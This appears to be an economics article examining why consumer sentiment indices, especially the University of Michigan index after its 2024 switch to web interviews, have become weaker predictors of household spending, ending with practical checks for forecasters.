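Much of the difference seems to come from which questions each index includes. Questions about jobs in the respondent's area, which are only in the Conference Board index, generally had the most predictive power. The Michigan question about how the household's finances compare with a year earlier had almost none.

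In the out-of-sample test, the Conference Board index lowered the RMSE of forecasts of total spending by 14% in 1982–89, but its predictive power weakened in the early 1990s. The Michigan index made the forecasts worse in the 1980s and over the whole test period. The link between the surveys and spending was therefore already unstable thirty years ago. Ludvigson concluded in *Consumer Confidence and Consumer Spending* (2004) that other economic and financial indicators contain much of the information in the surveys.

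A Bank of Canada study, *The Usefulness of Consumer Confidence Indexes in the United States*, partly defends the use of these indices. Its model allows only large swings in confidence to affect spending, and it recommends paying attention to confidence especially when economic or political uncertainty is high. By that reasoning, the indices should have been worth watching in the years since 2020.

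Mustre-del-Río and Nichols of the Kansas City Fed returned to the question in *Forecasting with Feelings* (May 2025), when sentiment was falling but spending was fairly stable. Their core model used growth in real spending and real labour income in the current and three previous quarters. They built six versions of this model and averaged the forecasts. Three versions added the Michigan index, the Conference Board index or both, and the other three added one or both of the two expectations indices.

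The averaged forecasts were very similar to the core model's over the past 30 years, at horizons of one to four quarters. For the next two quarters of 2025, they differed by less than half a percentage point. But most of this is not an out-of-sample test, because the coefficients were estimated on data from 1967–2019, which covers many of the same years. Such overlap usually makes the larger model look better, so the lack of a visible improvement is still informative. The study compares the forecasts in charts, though, where small gains would be hard to see.

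### A daily composite to correct the Michigan index

By 2026 the link between sentiment and spending looked even weaker. The Chicago Fed's *Reassessing the Relationship Between Consumer Sentiment and Spending* (2026) compares the Michigan and Conference Board indices with annual growth in real household spending over ten-year windows. Before 2020 the average correlation was 0.69 for Michigan and 0.60 for the Conference Board. By March 2026 it was near zero for Michigan and around 0.35 for the Conference Board. The latest windows still include the large swings of 2020 and 2021, which distort the correlation. However, the Chicago Fed finds that the weakening outlasted the pandemic recession.

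The Michigan index then fell to a record low of 44.8 in May 2026, although real spending had grown by 2.1% over the year to April.

The Chicago Fed's economists suspected that part of the problem was specific to the Michigan index, and tried to correct it with other measures of sentiment. They combined the Michigan and Conference Board indices with four daily series from January 2018 onwards:

- Morning Consult's online survey, which uses the same five questions as the Michigan index
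- the Rasmussen consumer index, from another large survey
- the San Francisco Fed's index of sentiment in news articles
- a Goldman Sachs index of economic sentiment on social media

In simplified form, their model splits each Michigan reading into

Mₜ = Cₜ + mₜ, with mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + vₜ

where C is sentiment on the Michigan scale, estimated from all the series, and m is an error specific to Michigan. C tends to return to an average, but m can drift without limit. The model therefore treats a lasting gap that appears only in the Michigan index as measurement error. It does not use the date of the survey's move from telephone to web interviews in 2024, but it still finds the break in early 2024. The estimated error was about 10 points just after the move and 25 to 30 points by spring 2026.

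Morning Consult's index accounts for 93% of the variation in the composite, so the correction largely replaces one survey with another. If Morning Consult's respondents had become unusually cheerful, the composite would be too high. The other daily series also diverged from the Michigan index, which makes this less likely to explain the whole gap, but a gap between two surveys does not by itself show which one is wrong.

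The correction raised the forecast of annual spending growth in October 2026 from 1.3% with the Michigan index to 2.0% with the composite, in a model that also included past spending, income, share prices and bond yields. In a real-time test of forecasts since 2022, the composite generally did better than the Michigan index, but for most of that time both did worse than a model without sentiment. The composite moved ahead of that model only in late 2025, so the test does not yet show that forecasters need the corrected index.

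### Web interviews and politics

The Michigan index has been unusually low compared with other surveys since 2024, and sentiment in general has been less closely linked to spending since about 2020. The move to web interviews could explain the low Michigan readings but not the weaker link with spending.

The Michigan survey switched from telephone to web interviews between April and July 2024, raising the web share of the sample by a quarter each month. Econbrowser's *Why So Glum?* (2024) reports that the economists Cummings and Tedeschi estimated that the switch lowered the index by 8.9 points, or more than 11%. According to Morning Consult, they compared telephone and web respondents during the transition and checked the result against Morning Consult's own index. The university estimated a drop of 6.6 points.

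The Michigan team had run a parallel web survey since 2017, and Hsu stresses that its sentiment index had a correlation of 0.97 with the telephone version. This is good evidence that the two moved together, but a correlation would not reveal a constant difference in level. Some individual questions had much lower correlations. For expected income it was only 0.14, because the share of web respondents who chose "stay the same" ranged from 18% to 62%, compared with 22% to 29% on the telephone. A forecaster who uses detailed series would have to check each one separately.

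The university decided against an official correction. Hsu explains in *U-M consumer sentiment surveys remain robust measurement of economic behavior* (2024) that the effect varies by question and that no single adjustment would suit all users, who can make their own adjustments using the published individual responses.

In July 2026 Hsu (2026) answered the critics again in *Sentiment, Web-Based Data Collection, and Partisanship*. The previous official low, in June 2022, was 50.0 by telephone, but the parallel web survey gave 46.3. The May 2026 reading of 44.8 is therefore a record low on web data too. However, the change of method accounts for 3.7 of the 5.2 points between the two official lows, and the remaining 1.5 points are well within sampling error. The university's June 2026 release, *Consumer confidence rises as gas prices ease*, gives 4.8 points as the smallest statistically significant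 monthly change, and the web sample in 2022 was much smaller. It is safer to say that sentiment was about as low in May 2026 as in June 2022.

Others blame politics. Stay-At-Home Macro's *Consumer Sentiment Isn't Politics, but Politics Is Reshaping It* quotes Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, who called the index "just a political survey" and pointed to how closely Democrats' and independents' answers correlate. But their answers would also correlate if both groups were reacting to high prices.

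The partisan gap is large. In May 2026 the index was 84.6 among Republicans, 40.6 among independents and 32.8 among Democrats. The share of Republicans in the sample also fell below its historical range in March 2025. Hsu replies that the share fell after the change of president, not after the move to the web, and that Gallup's polls found a similar shift in the population. Hsu also says that the sample's mix of Republican and Democratic counties now matches the country better than it did under telephone interviewing.

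Even if the sample had too few Republicans, moving 5% of it from Democrats to Republicans would raise the index by only 0.05 × (84.6 − 32.8), or about 2.6 points, a small part of the error that the Chicago Fed estimates. Hsu also notes that the national index follows the answers of independents. This is reassuring but not decisive, because Hsu reports that independents in the web survey lean slightly towards the mood of whichever party is out of power.

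Politics may matter more for sudden changes in consumer sentiment than for its average level. The Conference Board index jumped from 91.9 to 103.3 in November 2026, according to Dow Jones' *U.S. Consumer Confidence Came Roaring Back in November* (2026). Econbrowser's *November Confidence Boost Interpreted* (2026) traces the jump to the expectations of Democrats and independents, presumably because of the midterm elections. The Conference Board's economist also cited better views of the job market. The Michigan index rose from 51.5 to 55.7 in early December, according to Reuters' *US consumer sentiment improves further in early December* (2026). Econbrowser's *Preliminary UMich Sentiment Upside Surprise* (2026) finds that Republicans' expectations had moved in the opposite direction to everyone else's since the election. If households change their survey answers after an election but not their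 spending, a model estimated in less partisan times will overstate the effect on spending.

### High prices and unequal spending

High prices are a more natural explanation for years of low sentiment. Households may compare today's prices with those they remember, so sentiment can stay low long after inflation has slowed, even while spending grows normally. In June 2026, for the third month in a row, more than half of Michigan survey respondents said without prompting that high prices were hurting their finances.

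But some of the fall in sentiment that spring was a response to new events. According to Hsu's *Preliminary Results for June 2026*, expected inflation for the coming year rose from 3.4% in February, before the conflict with Iran, to 4.8% in May, and sentiment improved when petrol prices eased.

The Chicago Fed cites earlier work by Brave and Herbstman, which found that the Michigan index had a lower average level after 2020 and responded less to unemployment and more to real income. This change helps explain why a good job market did not raise the index. Low sentiment also contributed to the false recession alarm of July 2022.

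People may also judge the country more harshly than their own situation. Axios' *Personal finance-economy sentiment gap widens* describes a Federal Reserve survey from October 2025 in which 73% of adults said they were at least doing OK financially, but only a quarter rated the national economy as good or excellent. Two of the five Michigan questions are about the national economy, and answers to those could become much more negative without affecting what households buy.

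Unequal spending is another possibility, because a sentiment index gives people equal weight regardless of how much they spend. Suppose the richest fifth of households do 40% of the spending. If their sentiment rises by 10 points and everyone else's falls by 10, the index falls by 6 points, but an average weighted by spending falls by only 2. There is some evidence of such a split in the June 2026 survey, where 28% of respondents with the largest stock holdings mentioned asset values as a benefit to their finances, compared with 4% of those with the smallest. In October, sentiment dropped steeply among people with lower incomes or smaller portfolios, according to Hsu's *Preliminary Results for October 2026*.

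This plausibly explains the weaker link with spending, but not why the Michigan index is so much lower than Morning Consult's, which uses the same questions and is also not weighted by spending. High prices do not explain that gap either. A direct test would be to weight the individual Michigan responses by income and check whether the new index follows spending more closely.

### Checks for a working forecaster

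A simple way to detect a change is to plot the errors of the model with and without the survey over a moving window, as the Chicago Fed did with 12-month averages. Such plots can mislead, because 12 successive monthly forecasts of annual growth cover many of the same months. The composite's lead since late 2025, for example, could easily be luck.

Regular re-estimation helps the model adjust, but slowly. Suppose the survey shifts permanently and only the model's intercept needs to change. If an expanding sample has 100 quarters from before the shift, the intercept will have made about 7% (8/108) of the needed adjustment after two years. With a rolling window of 40 quarters, it will have made 20% (8/40).

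If the date of the change is known, the forecaster can do better by adding a step variable. For the Michigan survey, it would be 0 until March 2024, then 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in the next three months, and 1 from July. This requires estimating only one extra coefficient, but it works only if the effect is constant, and the Chicago Fed's estimates suggest that the gap has kept growing. Using monthly changes in the index instead of its level confines the error to the four transition months, at about 2 points in each, but discards any information in the level.

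Correcting a forecast by its recent average error is quicker, but risky when the problem is temporary. If ECB staff had added the 0.4-point bias of 2021 to their PMI nowcasts for 2022, the average error would have shrunk from 0.3 points to 0.1 points, with the opposite sign. Adding the 0.3-point bias of 2022 to the nowcasts for 2023, which were unbiased, would have introduced a bias of 0.3 points.

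A few extreme quarters can determine a model's coefficients, so they need separate treatment. The Kansas City Fed ended its estimation sample in 2019 to exclude the pandemic. This prevents distorted coefficients but discards any evidence that the relationship between surveys and the economy has changed since. A forecaster can instead keep every quarter and weight each by the inverse of its error variance, so a quarter with shocks ten times the usual size gets a hundredth of the weight. Forecasts for extreme quarters should still be scored separately to measure accuracy in crises.

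When the right correction is uncertain, it helps to run the forecast with each plausible one. Adding 8.9 points to the May 2026 Michigan reading gives about 54, while the Chicago Fed's estimate of the error implies a corrected reading of 70 to 75. If the choice changes the forecast substantially, the survey is adding uncertainty that the model's usual error bands leave out. A forecaster whose model does just as well without the series can drop it, keep recording what the model would have predicted with it, and restore it if those predictions improve over several years.
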